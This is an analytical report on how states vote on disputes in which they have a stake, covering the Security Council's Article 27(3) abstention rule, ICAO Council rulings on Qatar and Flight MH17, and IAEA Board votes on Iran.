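The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which deals with sanctions and force. The Charter's sponsors argued that the permanent members could not be expected to act in so serious a matter because of a decision they had not agreed to. Many other states accepted that a great power should be able to block enforcement that might involve its own soldiers. When some smaller states resisted the veto, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated it, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

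A party that abstains does not block the resolution. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, note that governments widely accepted this from the start but were less sure about permanent members who abstained by choice. Practice soon established that those abstentions do not block a resolution either, and in 1973 the Council adopted a resolution that no permanent member had voted for. If one party abstains today, a resolution needs nine votes from the other 14 members.

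### From early abstentions to disuse

The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official record of the Council's early practice, shows that within weeks of their first meeting, members disagreed about when parties to a dispute had to abstain. In February 1946 the Council discussed British troops in Greece. When someone asked whether the parties could vote, the Australian president replied that the abstention rule applied only once the Council had declared the matter a dispute, and everybody voted. The Soviet delegate then said he would vote against an Egyptian draft stating that the troops did not threaten peace. Others answered that the draft fell under Chapter VI, so neither he nor the British delegate could vote. He disagreed, and the Council settled for a statement by its president.

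Later that month, Syria and Lebanon complained about French and British troops on their territory. France and Britain denied that there was a dispute but abstained anyway. The Soviet Union, which was not a party, vetoed the American draft resolution because it thought the text too weak.

The Corfu Channel case of 1947 shows the same gap in the rule, and it is one of the few disputes in which a court later ruled on the same question. Britain accused Albania over mines that had damaged two British warships. Britain voted to set up a sub-committee on the evidence, after the Council's president said that this was not a Chapter VI decision, but abstained when the Council voted on whether Albania must have known of the mines. The Soviet Union, Albania's ally, vetoed the finding. The Council then recommended that the two states go to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which held in 1949 that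 nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain had obeyed the recusal rule, but the rule did not stop Albania's ally from blocking a finding that the Court later confirmed on the question of Albania's knowledge.

India and Pakistan followed the rule most faithfully. Security Council Report found that each abstained on every resolution about their conflict that came to a vote during its Council term in the early 1950s. Egypt abstained once in 1950 and cited the rule. Argentina cited it too in June 1960, when the Council considered how the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann had been taken from Argentina to Israel. No member has clearly applied it since. The United States abstained "in the spirit" of the rule in 1978 on a matter that was probably not a dispute, and Britain did not take part in a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980 but did not give the rule as its reason. The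 legal scholar Enrico Milano counted 16 failures to follow the rule between 1952 and 1990.

Egypt had tried to extend the rule in 1951, when the Council took up Israel's complaint about Egyptian restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal. Five of the 11 members had sent Egypt similar complaints, and Egypt argued that this made them parties to the dispute. The five replied that the only parties were Israel and Egypt, and that a political council would always contain members with interests in a dispute. A resolution then needed seven votes, and if the five had abstained, only six members could have voted. Egypt suggested asking the ICJ, but no Council member sponsored the request, and all five voted for the resolution.

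### Who decides that there is a dispute

The ICJ said in 1971 that the rule applies only after the Council has determined that a dispute exists and which members are parties to it. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter*, Andreas Paulus explains that in UN practice the veto also covers the question of whether the rule applies. An accused permanent member can therefore veto the decision that would have taken away its veto, which lawyers call the double veto.

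In 1946, some delegates proposed treating the preliminary question as procedural, because otherwise a single permanent member could make the rule useless. A permanent member objected that nobody could say whether a dispute existed without looking at its substance. The Council decided not to vote on the proposal, and it has never held a formal vote on whether a member was a party to a dispute.

The timing of an objection also matters. In 1976 France vetoed a draft resolution against its planned referendum on the island of Mayotte, which the Comoros claimed. Several members then said that France should not have voted, and the president ruled that they should have objected before the vote.

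### Ukraine

On 15 March 2014 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have declared the next day's referendum in Crimea invalid. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) points out that the draft fell within Chapter VI because it urged the parties to seek "the peaceful resolution of this dispute". All four conditions for requiring Russia to abstain seemed to be met, yet no Council member said that it had to. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule well, and that the other permanent members may have worried about losing their own votes in later cases.

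After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its aggression. This time Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter", but only after the vote. The 2014 draft had 13 votes in favour and the 2022 draft had 11, and no other permanent member voted against either. If Russia had abstained and nobody else had changed their vote, both would have passed. But China abstained both times knowing that Russia would block the text, and might have voted no if its vote had been decisive.

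Peters (2023), in *The war in Ukraine and legal limitations on Russian vetoes*, argues that when a state vetoes a resolution to shield its own manifest aggression, the Council should count the veto as an abstention. Her argument is limited to such vetoes. She bases it on the purpose of Article 27(3) and the duty to use treaty rights in good faith. She would let the General Assembly or the ICJ decide whether a veto was abusive. She accepts that states have not drawn this conclusion and have practical reasons not to.

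Her reading also raises the same difficulty as in 1951. She describes the dispute as one between Russia and "Ukraine (and its allies)". If the United States, Britain and France had counted as parties to it in February 2022, the draft's 11 votes would have fallen to eight, one short of the nine it needed.

Russia vetoed two European amendments on Ukraine in February 2025. At a meeting that November, nine states from outside the Council, two of them speaking for larger groups, called for members to respect the rule, but no Council member made the same call.

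Bahrain also voted on its own case, in March 2026, when the Council condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and the Gulf states as a breach of international law. Bahrain was one of the states attacked, held a Council seat and had drafted the resolution. *UN Security Council Blames Iran* (Lauria, 2026), an account hostile to the decision, reports that the resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. It would have passed without Bahrain's vote. Bahrain may have been free to vote, because the resolution called the attacks a "serious threat to international peace and security", which resembles the wording of Chapter VII. China complained that the text ignored the root cause of the war. The United States, which had attacked Iran, could have vetoed any text that blamed its own actions.

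### Complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Article VI allows a member that suspects another of a breach to complain to the Security Council, which may then investigate. Negotiators considered asking the permanent members to give up their veto over such investigations, but did not adopt the idea.

Russia made the first complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention in October 2022, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme on Ukrainian territory. It proposed an investigation by a commission of all 15 Security Council members, which would have included Russia and the United States. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained, several because they saw no credible evidence.

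There is a good legal argument that Russia and the United States should both have abstained. The Council's power to investigate disputes comes from Article 34, which is in Chapter VI, and an accusation that a state has broken a treaty is a dispute if the state denies it. On this view, a permanent member cannot lawfully veto an investigation into its own laboratories. That would remove the procedure's oddest feature, which is that five of the treaty's members can stop inquiries into themselves.

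Abstention by the accused member would not have changed the result in 2022, when the proposal was seven votes short. Britain and France would also have kept their vetoes, because Russia had not accused them. Even if an investigation proved that a permanent member had committed a breach, that member could veto sanctions under Chapter VII. The elected members' reasons suggest that the Council was right to reject this complaint, but the same three members could have vetoed a well-founded one against a permanent member.

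### Attempts to revive the rule

Some lawyers think the rule has lapsed because states ignored it for so long, but *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) argues that it remains valid. Governments have kept invoking the rule, and they called for full adherence to it in the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration on UN reform. *Nemo Judex in Re Sua and the "Standing Mandate" Procedure* (Serdiuk, 2026) dates the renewed interest in the rule to 2023 and names Austria, Italy and Liechtenstein among the states behind it.

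Kato proposes using the text of a draft resolution to determine who the parties are. This would avoid a separate vote, but it would let the drafters influence who loses the right to vote. A hostile majority could describe a permanent member as a party to stop it from voting.

Security Council Report discusses several other ways to get members to abstain from voting on their own disputes. Drafters could cite Chapter VI explicitly, so that a party could not claim to be voting under Chapter VII. All 193 UN members could sign a promise to abstain. The Council itself could define "dispute" and "party", though its permanent members have little reason to help. The General Assembly could pass its own definition, but this would carry less legal weight, and negotiations might leave it so vague that it gave members new excuses. The Assembly could also ask the ICJ, as Egypt wanted in 1951, but governments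 would then have no control over the answer. None of these requires amending the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify.

Since 2022 the General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it. It had held 21 such meetings by late October 2026, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026). Serdiuk suggests that the Assembly could also assess whether a veto was lawful. For now it can only debate, and Security Council Report finds that the procedure has made vetoes more transparent but not rarer.

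### Vetoes cast for friends

Even a fully revived rule would leave most of the veto intact, because permanent members often use it to protect other states. They cast 320 vetoes up to the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 94 by the United States. The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on the war in Syria since 2011. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with South Africa.

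These totals are only a rough measure of biased judgment. Many vetoes had nothing to do with a violation, including 37 that the Soviet Union used during the Cold War to keep new members out of the UN. A state may also have an honest reason to reject a draft that its opponents wrote. The totals also leave out resolutions that governments never put to a vote because they expected a veto, so they understate how much the veto protects states from judgment.

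Permanent members have also used the veto against investigators. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end 14 years of UN expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Britain said Russia was receiving North Korean ballistic missiles for its war in Ukraine. Britain compared this veto to the September 2026 veto of the panel on Iran, which Massoud reports. China and Russia, which deny that the sanctions on Iran are still in force, had already rejected eight experts whom the UN's staff proposed for that panel. The abstention rule in Article 27(3) does not apply to these votes, because sanctions fall under Chapter VII.

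On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls. The draft made autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only basis for talks and received 11 votes in favour, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. Russia is not a party to that dispute, so it could have voted even under the strictest reading of the recusal rule.

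## The aviation council that acts as a court

In the Security Council, the duty to abstain depends on whether there is a dispute and who is a party to it, and members avoid settling either point. The Chicago Convention has a simpler recusal rule. It gives the ICAO Council the task of judging disputes and bars every party to a dispute from voting, with no exception for great powers or serious cases. No member has a veto, so the Council shows how governments judge one another when neither the accused nor a single ally can block the decision.

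### What Article 84 provides

Article 84 covers disagreements between members over what the Convention means or how it applies. If negotiation fails, any state concerned can ask the Council to decide, and the parties to the dispute cannot vote. The loser can appeal either to arbitrators whom both sides accept or to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and must notify the Council of the appeal within 60 days. In most matters, an appeal suspends the Council's decision. The outcome of the appeal is final.

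The Convention also requires a majority of all Council members for a decision, which means 19 votes out of 36. This greatly weakens the recusal rule. When an accused state with a seat cannot vote, its accusers still need 19 votes, so not voting helps it as much as voting against the finding would. But a complainant with a seat loses a vote it would certainly have cast for the finding.

### Complaints that ended without a ruling

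The Convention took effect in 1947, but the Council did not rule on the merits of a dispute until 2025. Earlier complaints ended in other ways:

| Complaint | Subject | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| India against Pakistan, 1952 | Pakistan kept Indian aircraft bound for Afghanistan out of a zone along its western border | The two states agreed on air corridors |
| Britain against Spain, 1967 | Spain closed airspace near Gibraltar's airport | The Council postponed the case indefinitely |
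| Pakistan against India, 1971 | India banned Pakistani aircraft after hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore | India lost an appeal over the Council's authority, and the two states later settled |
| Cuba against the United States, 1996 | The United States restricted Cuban flights over its territory | The two states settled |
| United States against 15 European states, 2000 | The European Union restricted older aircraft fitted with noise-reducing kits | The EU dropped the restriction, and the United States ended its case |

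The Council's own rules encourage this. It must consider early on whether to invite the parties to negotiate, and it can suspend a case while they talk, help them negotiate or appoint conciliators. Appeals add delay. In the 1971 case, the ICJ held that a state could appeal as soon as the Council decided it had authority to hear a complaint, without waiting for a ruling on the merits. Such an appeal can take two years, and by then the governments may have reconciled. Council members with no stake in a dispute over air routes also had little to gain by offending either side.

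Airlines often got their routes back, so settlement was not necessarily a failure. But a settlement depends on each side's bargaining power as well as its rights, and it leaves no verdict to compare with later ones.

### Qatar's complaint

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut diplomatic relations with Qatar. They closed their airports and airspace to Qatari-registered aircraft, and required other airlines to get approval before flying between their territory and Qatar. They said Qatar had broken agreements it made with them in Riyadh in 2013 and 2014, and other obligations, including on counter-terrorism.

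Qatar filed an application with ICAO ten days later, but the staff found deficiencies in it. In July the Council held a special session, which dealt mainly with emergency routes over the high seas. The Council did not address whether the closures were legal, as the four states had urged. On 30 October Qatar filed two new complaints, one under the Chicago Convention and one under a separate agreement on transit flights.

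The four states raised two objections in March 2018. The first was that an aviation council had no authority to judge the case, because the real dispute was about Qatar's conduct and the closures were lawful countermeasures, meaning otherwise illegal acts that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The second was that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. On 29 June 2018 the Council rejected the objections by 23 votes to four, with six abstentions, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020). Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had seats but could not vote, which left 33 voters.

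The Council voted separately on the transit complaint. Eighteen members voted against the accused states' objections and two voted for them, with five abstentions, according to the ICJ's judgment in *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article II* (2020). The Council had asked whether to accept the objections, which required 19 votes. If it had asked whether to reject them, the 18 votes would have been one short of the threshold. The accused states had wanted a threshold of 17, a simple majority of the 33 members entitled to vote, but the two votes for their objections would still have been too few.

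The four appealed, and on 14 July 2020 the ICJ unanimously rejected their appeal. It held that a disagreement about the Convention is still a disagreement about the Convention when it is part of a wider quarrel, and that a state cannot take a case away from the Council by basing its defence on another area of law. It also found that Qatar had made a genuine attempt to negotiate within ICAO and that more talks had no reasonable chance of success.

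The Council never ruled on the closures themselves. The four states reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a broader reconciliation.

Even so, the 2018 vote is some of the better evidence that a political council can reach a legally sound decision when both sides have powerful friends. Qatar hosts a large American air base, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy large amounts of Western arms, so a simple split between blocs cannot explain a result of 23 to four. All 16 judges later agreed that the appeal should fail. But many governments had their own reason to favour Qatar, since their airlines depend on open air routes. The decision also did the accused little harm, because it only allowed the case to continue.

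### Whether delegates under instructions can judge

In their appeal, the four states argued that the Council could not properly decide the case. If it heard their defence, it would have to examine whether Qatar had supported terrorism or interfered in their affairs, which they thought it was poorly equipped to do. If it refused to hear that defence, it would decide only half the dispute. They said either course would offend "judicial propriety", the idea that a court should decline a case it cannot decide in a proper judicial manner.

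The ICJ found it hard to apply the concept of judicial propriety to the ICAO Council, because it did not regard the Council as a court. It added that the Council could examine matters outside aviation if it did so only to decide an aviation dispute. This answered the objection about subject matter, but left open whether delegates who vote on instructions can weigh evidence fairly.

The four states also complained about the Council's procedure. They said it had not deliberated or given reasons, had put their two objections to a single vote, had voted by secret ballot although they had asked for an open vote, and had given the four of them together only as much speaking time as Qatar. The Court held that the Council had answered an objective question of law correctly and that its procedure had not been fundamentally unfair. That reasoning works for legal questions because the Court can answer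 them again. A council's careless finding of fact, such as who fired a missile, would be much harder to correct because the Court would have to go through the evidence from the beginning.

Two judges paid more attention to the delegates' instructions. Judge Gevorgian observed that delegates on the Council follow instructions from their governments and do mostly technical and administrative work. He concluded that the Court should not assume that the principles governing its own authority apply equally to the Council's authority.

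Berman, in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman*, went further. The states that brought the appeal had appointed him as judge ad hoc, a judge whom a party appoints for a single case when it has no national on the bench. He still agreed that their appeal had to fail, which makes his criticism of the Council more credible. He was the only judge, though, to vote against the Court's separate finding that the Council had jurisdiction over Qatar's complaint.

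Berman did not regard the Council as a judicial organ. Besides the instructions, he pointed to the rules that let it negotiate and conciliate, which suit the head of a technical agency better than a tribunal. He also noted that the Convention describes decisions on appeal, but not the Council's own, as "final and binding". He suggested instead that the Council uses its expertise to give authoritative rulings on what the Convention means. These rulings would apply to all members, including those outside the dispute.

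If Berman is right, governments would have a stronger reason to be impartial, because each would be subject to the rule it had voted for, whoever brought the next case. But his approach helps less when the main disagreement is about facts, as it was in the first case the Council decided on the merits.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian rebels were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. They included 196 Dutch citizens, 43 Malaysians and 38 Australian citizens or residents (UN News, 2025).

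The Netherlands and Australia brought a complaint against Russia in March 2022 under Article 3 bis of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted the article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Council dismissed Russia's objection to its authority in March 2023. In June 2024 Russia left the proceedings, saying that it did not recognise ICAO's jurisdiction in the case, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025). Kommersant's *МИД России* adds that Russia also left because the organisation had refused to hold an independent investigation and because Russia considered the Council's majority biased.

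The Council continued without Russia. On 12 May 2025 it found that Russia had broken Article 3 bis and that the complaint was well founded in fact and in law. ICAO published no vote count. The Dutch government described a "large majority" (*ICAO Council*, 2025), and the UK government described a "clear majority" (*MH17*).

The Council then had to choose a remedy. The complainants wanted it to order Russia to negotiate over reparations, and to oversee the talks so that they followed a timetable. The Council adopted its reasoned decision on 30 June 2025. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) reports that ICAO had not published the text by March 2026, but that Russia attached it to its appeal. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports that the Russian foreign ministry complained that the Council had demanded talks on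 reparations, so the complainants seem to have won at least part of what they asked for.

Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. Its main argument is that the Council had no authority to decide the case because the Convention does not apply to armed conflict. Russia relies on Article 89, under which the Convention does not affect members' "freedom of action" in war. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence, the finding that the conduct was Russia's, and the Council's power to order what it did.

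The Council addressed the argument about war in a passage Pezzano quotes, accepting that lawful self-defence, or operations that respect the laws of war, would not break Article 3 bis. Pezzano would go further and deny an aggressor any protection under Article 89. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body had determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

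Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026. The Netherlands and Australia were due to reply before the oral hearings, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that in early November Russia still presented the appeal as a way to expose the bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed it. Russia also calls the Council's verdict a "pre-arranged decision" and accuses the Council of violating its own procedure, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*. The appeal suspends the Council's decision until the ICJ rules. If the ICJ overturns the decision because the Convention does not apply in war, its ruling will not settle whether the Council was right about the missile.

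### Testing the MH17 verdict

The Council was probably right about the facts. Investigators from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine had already concluded that a Russian-made Buk missile hit the aircraft and, according to Courthouse News, traced it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian, tried in their absence, of murder. It acquitted a third Russian for lack of evidence. In July 2025, two months after the Council's vote, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible.

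Much of the evidence came from the states that brought the complaint. The Dutch led both the safety inquiry and the criminal investigation, and Ukraine, which had closed only part of its airspace, had its own reasons to blame Russia. The Council's rules allow it to order its own inquiry, and Russia has a fair point that the Council might have done so before making its first finding of this kind. But in July 2015 Russia had vetoed a Security Council draft resolution that would have created an international tribunal for the case. Russia also gave up the chance to contest the evidence before the aviation council when it left the proceedings there.

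The ICJ made no finding in 2024 about who shot down MH17. Ukraine had sued under a treaty on the financing of terrorism, and the Court held that this treaty did not cover the supply of weapons. Kommersant's report that the Court rejected accusations about MH17 is therefore misleading.

A correct verdict is not enough to show that the Council was impartial, because a hostile council would also have found against Russia. The Council's membership gives a little more information. When it voted, nine of its 36 members belonged to NATO. If it applied the threshold it had used in Qatar's case, the finding needed 19 votes, so at least ten governments outside the alliance supported it. China, India, Brazil and South Africa also had seats, but without a published record nobody can tell whether they did. Australia could not vote, the Netherlands no longer had a seat, and Russia had lost its own in an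 election in October 2022. Malaysia, which had lost 43 citizens and helped with the investigation, could vote because it had not joined the complaint.

Several findings would count against the Council's impartiality. The full list of votes might show that governments voted with their allies, whatever they thought of the evidence. The ICJ might rule that the Council had ignored serious evidence from Russia. Or a similar case might show that the Council had treated a state friendly with the majority more leniently.

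In the 1980s the Council was much harder on the Soviet Union than on the United States after each shot down an airliner, with similar numbers of deaths. In 1984 it condemned the use of force in the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner, which had killed 269 people. In July 1988 an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290. The Council deplored the loss of life the following year but did not condemn the United States. It was using its general powers both times, and differences between the cases may justify some of the difference in treatment. The Soviet pilot had followed an aircraft that had strayed into Soviet airspace, whereas the American crew was fighting Iranian boats and mistook the airliner for a warplane. Even so, the two cases are probably the closest the Council's record comes to a test of whether it treats different states alike for similar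 acts.

A newer case will not settle the question. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people, and later said its forces had mistaken it for a hostile target. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain complained to the Council, which rejected Iran's objections in March 2025. Iran appealed the next month, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025). A ruling against Iran would be the second against a rival of the Western powers. The Council can show that it is equally firm with their friends only if a state brings a case against one.

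### Reasons, secret ballots and the review of the rules

The Council's failure to give reasons in 2018 drew the most criticism. Qatar defended it as a natural consequence of the secret ballot, which the Council's general rules of procedure allow. Berman called this "not legally acceptable", because it gave a voting method priority over the Council's own rules for disputes and over the Convention. The Court was milder, observing only that it could best handle a future appeal if the Council explained its decision.

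In the MH17 case the Council did give reasons, which at least gives the ICJ something to review, but it adopted them seven weeks after the vote. When governments vote first and adopt reasons later, those reasons may show how the decision can be defended rather than why each government supported it.

A secret ballot lets a small state vote against a powerful one without fear of retaliation. It also keeps two governments that have agreed to protect each other's friends from checking whether the other kept its promise. But outsiders see only the vote total, so they can't tell whether a particular government followed the evidence or favored an ally.

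Secrecy does not free delegates from their governments' instructions, although it makes disobedience harder to detect. In the MH17 case, governments at least had time to change those instructions, because the hearings and written arguments ran over several Council sessions. It is not known whether any government reconsidered them.

The Council approved its dispute rules in 1957, modelling them on the ICJ's 1946 rules. ICAO's Legal Committee began reviewing them after Qatar's complaint. New rules could require a separate vote on each objection, a discussion before the vote, and written reasons that members approve when they vote. They could also direct the Council to appoint independent experts when the facts are disputed, which would address Russia's most reasonable complaint about the MH17 case.

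The review cannot replace the governments with judges, because the Convention names the Council as the body that decides. Changing this would require an amendment ratified by at least two-thirds of ICAO's 193 members, which can take a long time. Members agreed in 2016 to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 seats, and the change was still recent news in November 2026, when RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reported that Russia hoped a larger Council would be more effective. With 40 members, a finding needs 21 votes.

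According to UNN's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026), a Ukrainian report, Russia did not stand for a seat on the Council after Ukraine, the United States and European governments took a joint position against it. Article 84 bars a party from voting on its own dispute, but the party and its allies can still campaign over who sits on the Council that decides it.

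## Votes on nuclear and chemical weapons violations

When the ICAO Council judged Russia over Flight MH17, much of its evidence came from the states that had brought the complaint. The organisations that police nuclear and chemical weapons have their own inspectors, who report what they find. Governments then vote on whether the findings amount to a violation and what should follow. A government that wants to protect a friend must either contradict the inspectors or, as governments have often done, accept their report and argue that the friend's conduct does not deserve condemnation.

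### The American plan of 1946

The first plan for an international nuclear inspectorate would have abolished the Security Council veto over punishing states that broke the rules. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it for the United States on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the 11 Security Council members and Canada. An international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. Baruch doubted that fear alone would restrain anybody, because "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's external affairs minister, relays the passage on enforcement, in which Baruch listed five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and wilful interference with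 the authority, and said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal within days. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would have banned atomic weapons and destroyed existing stocks, which only the United States then had. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) comments that the authority would have decided by majority and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States". In March 1947 Gromyko himself told the Security Council that the majority might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill.

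He was right about the numbers. In December 1946 ten of the Commission's 12 members voted for a report based on the American plan, and the other two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The Soviet Union expected to be the one accused and could depend on only one of the 11 members that might judge it, so it had good reason to worry. The vote does not prove, however, that the ten would have convicted the Soviet Union if it were innocent.

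The plan may have failed for reasons other than its voting rule. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Their scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. Delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, thought that promising punishment added nothing and would probably make the Soviet Union refuse.

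The IAEA, founded in 1957, avoids this conflict by dividing the decision between two bodies. Its Board decides by majority whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, then refers the case to the Security Council, where permanent members can still veto action.

### How an inspector's report becomes a verdict

Before IAEA staff take a case to the Board, they ask the state to explain what they have found. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the series of steps they follow. If inspectors conclude that the state has broken its agreement, they report this to the Director General, who must send the report to the Board. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board then tells the state to remedy the violation and "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

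Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to the states with the most advanced nuclear technology in the world or in their region, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. The leading nuclear states are therefore nearly always among the judges. The Board counts only votes for and against, so in June 2011 it was able to report Syria to the UN Security Council over a suspected secret reactor by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. The finding would have failed under the ICAO Council's rule, because 17 votes are not a majority of the 35 members.

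The IAEA Statute has no rule barring a member accused of a violation from voting on its own case, though a member loses its vote if it falls two years behind on its contributions. The staff may not take instructions from individual governments, but the Director General works under the authority of the Board that appoints him.

Governments have the most discretion when deciding whether the facts amount to a violation. The IAEA calls a violation "non-compliance" but has never agreed a definition (Carlson 2022, *IAEA safeguards*). Carlson reads the term as a serious breach, which can include refusing to cooperate. Inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon, so safeguards agreements also let the Board act when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. Carlson thinks the Board still needs enough evidence to consider diversion more likely than not, and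 must take a reasonable explanation seriously.

The IAEA Statute does not make clear who decides whether a state has violated its obligations, because it makes inspectors responsible for "determining" compliance while the Board "finds" violations. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, argues that the Board should take full responsibility. That would be clearer, but it would leave the final decision to states with a stake in the outcome.

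### Twenty years of votes on Iran

In November 2003 the staff reported that Iran had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The Board deplored this but did not call it non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over suspending its enrichment work. Iran restarted part of its programme in August 2005. The next month the Board found that the failures described in the 2003 report constituted non-compliance. The evidence was almost two years old by then, but the state of the negotiations had changed.

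| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found non-compliance but put off the report to the Security Council |
| 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance again and put off the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded full compliance and information about the uranium stockpile |
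| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Recalled the 2025 finding and demanded access |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

The Board votes behind closed doors, so many of these counts come from diplomats, but the IAEA printed the June 2026 count in a footnote to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The later rows do not add up to 35 because one or two members did not vote. Venezuela was not allowed to take part in June 2026 (Oman Observer, *IAEA board passes resolution*, 2026), and one member missed the September vote because of unpaid contributions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).

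Twenty-five governments sat on the Board for both of the first two votes. Five of them, Russia, China, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, abstained in 2005 but voted for the resolution against Iran in 2006, and none moved the other way. Iran had given them a reason in January 2006, when it broke the agency's seals and resumed research on enrichment. But some governments also received concessions unrelated to whether Iran had broken its agreement. Russia and China obtained a promise that the Security Council would wait until March before acting. Egypt, which had just joined the Board, voted in favour after the sponsors added a reference to a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

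The Board could be lenient for diplomatic reasons too. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2016) describes the Director General's "final assessment" of December 2015, in which the staff concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on work relevant to a nuclear weapon. The Board closed the matter by consensus that same month, which cleared the way for the nuclear agreement Iran had just signed with six powers.

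In June 2025 the Board again condemned Iran for conduct that was partly over 20 years old. According to IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the staff had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The case went beyond reopening the 2015 file, because Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of the sites until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knew where it had gone. The resolution also cited Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019. But the timing suited the sponsors, because Britain, France and Germany had only until October 2025 to use the snapback clause. Iran announced a new enrichment plant the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

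Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but voted against doing so in 2026, although the case was hardly weaker. Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* reports that by then the agency had lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the level a bomb needs. Russia had meanwhile gone to war with Ukraine and bought Iranian drones, and both countries' relations with the United States had got much worse. But Iran's nuclear sites had also been bombed since the 2006 vote, so the change in votes is not conclusive evidence that friendship decided them.

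Burkina Faso and later Niger, which joined Russia and China in voting against, both had military governments close to Russia.

Support for action against Iran grew from 19 votes to 23 during the following year. Board members change only at the end of the General Conference each September, so the same 35 governments held seats in November 2025, June 2026 and early September 2026. The same three voted against each time, so the rise means that about four governments switched from abstaining to voting in favour. They may have switched because Iran had given inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the months before the last vote, or because the United States pressed them, but the totals don't show which.

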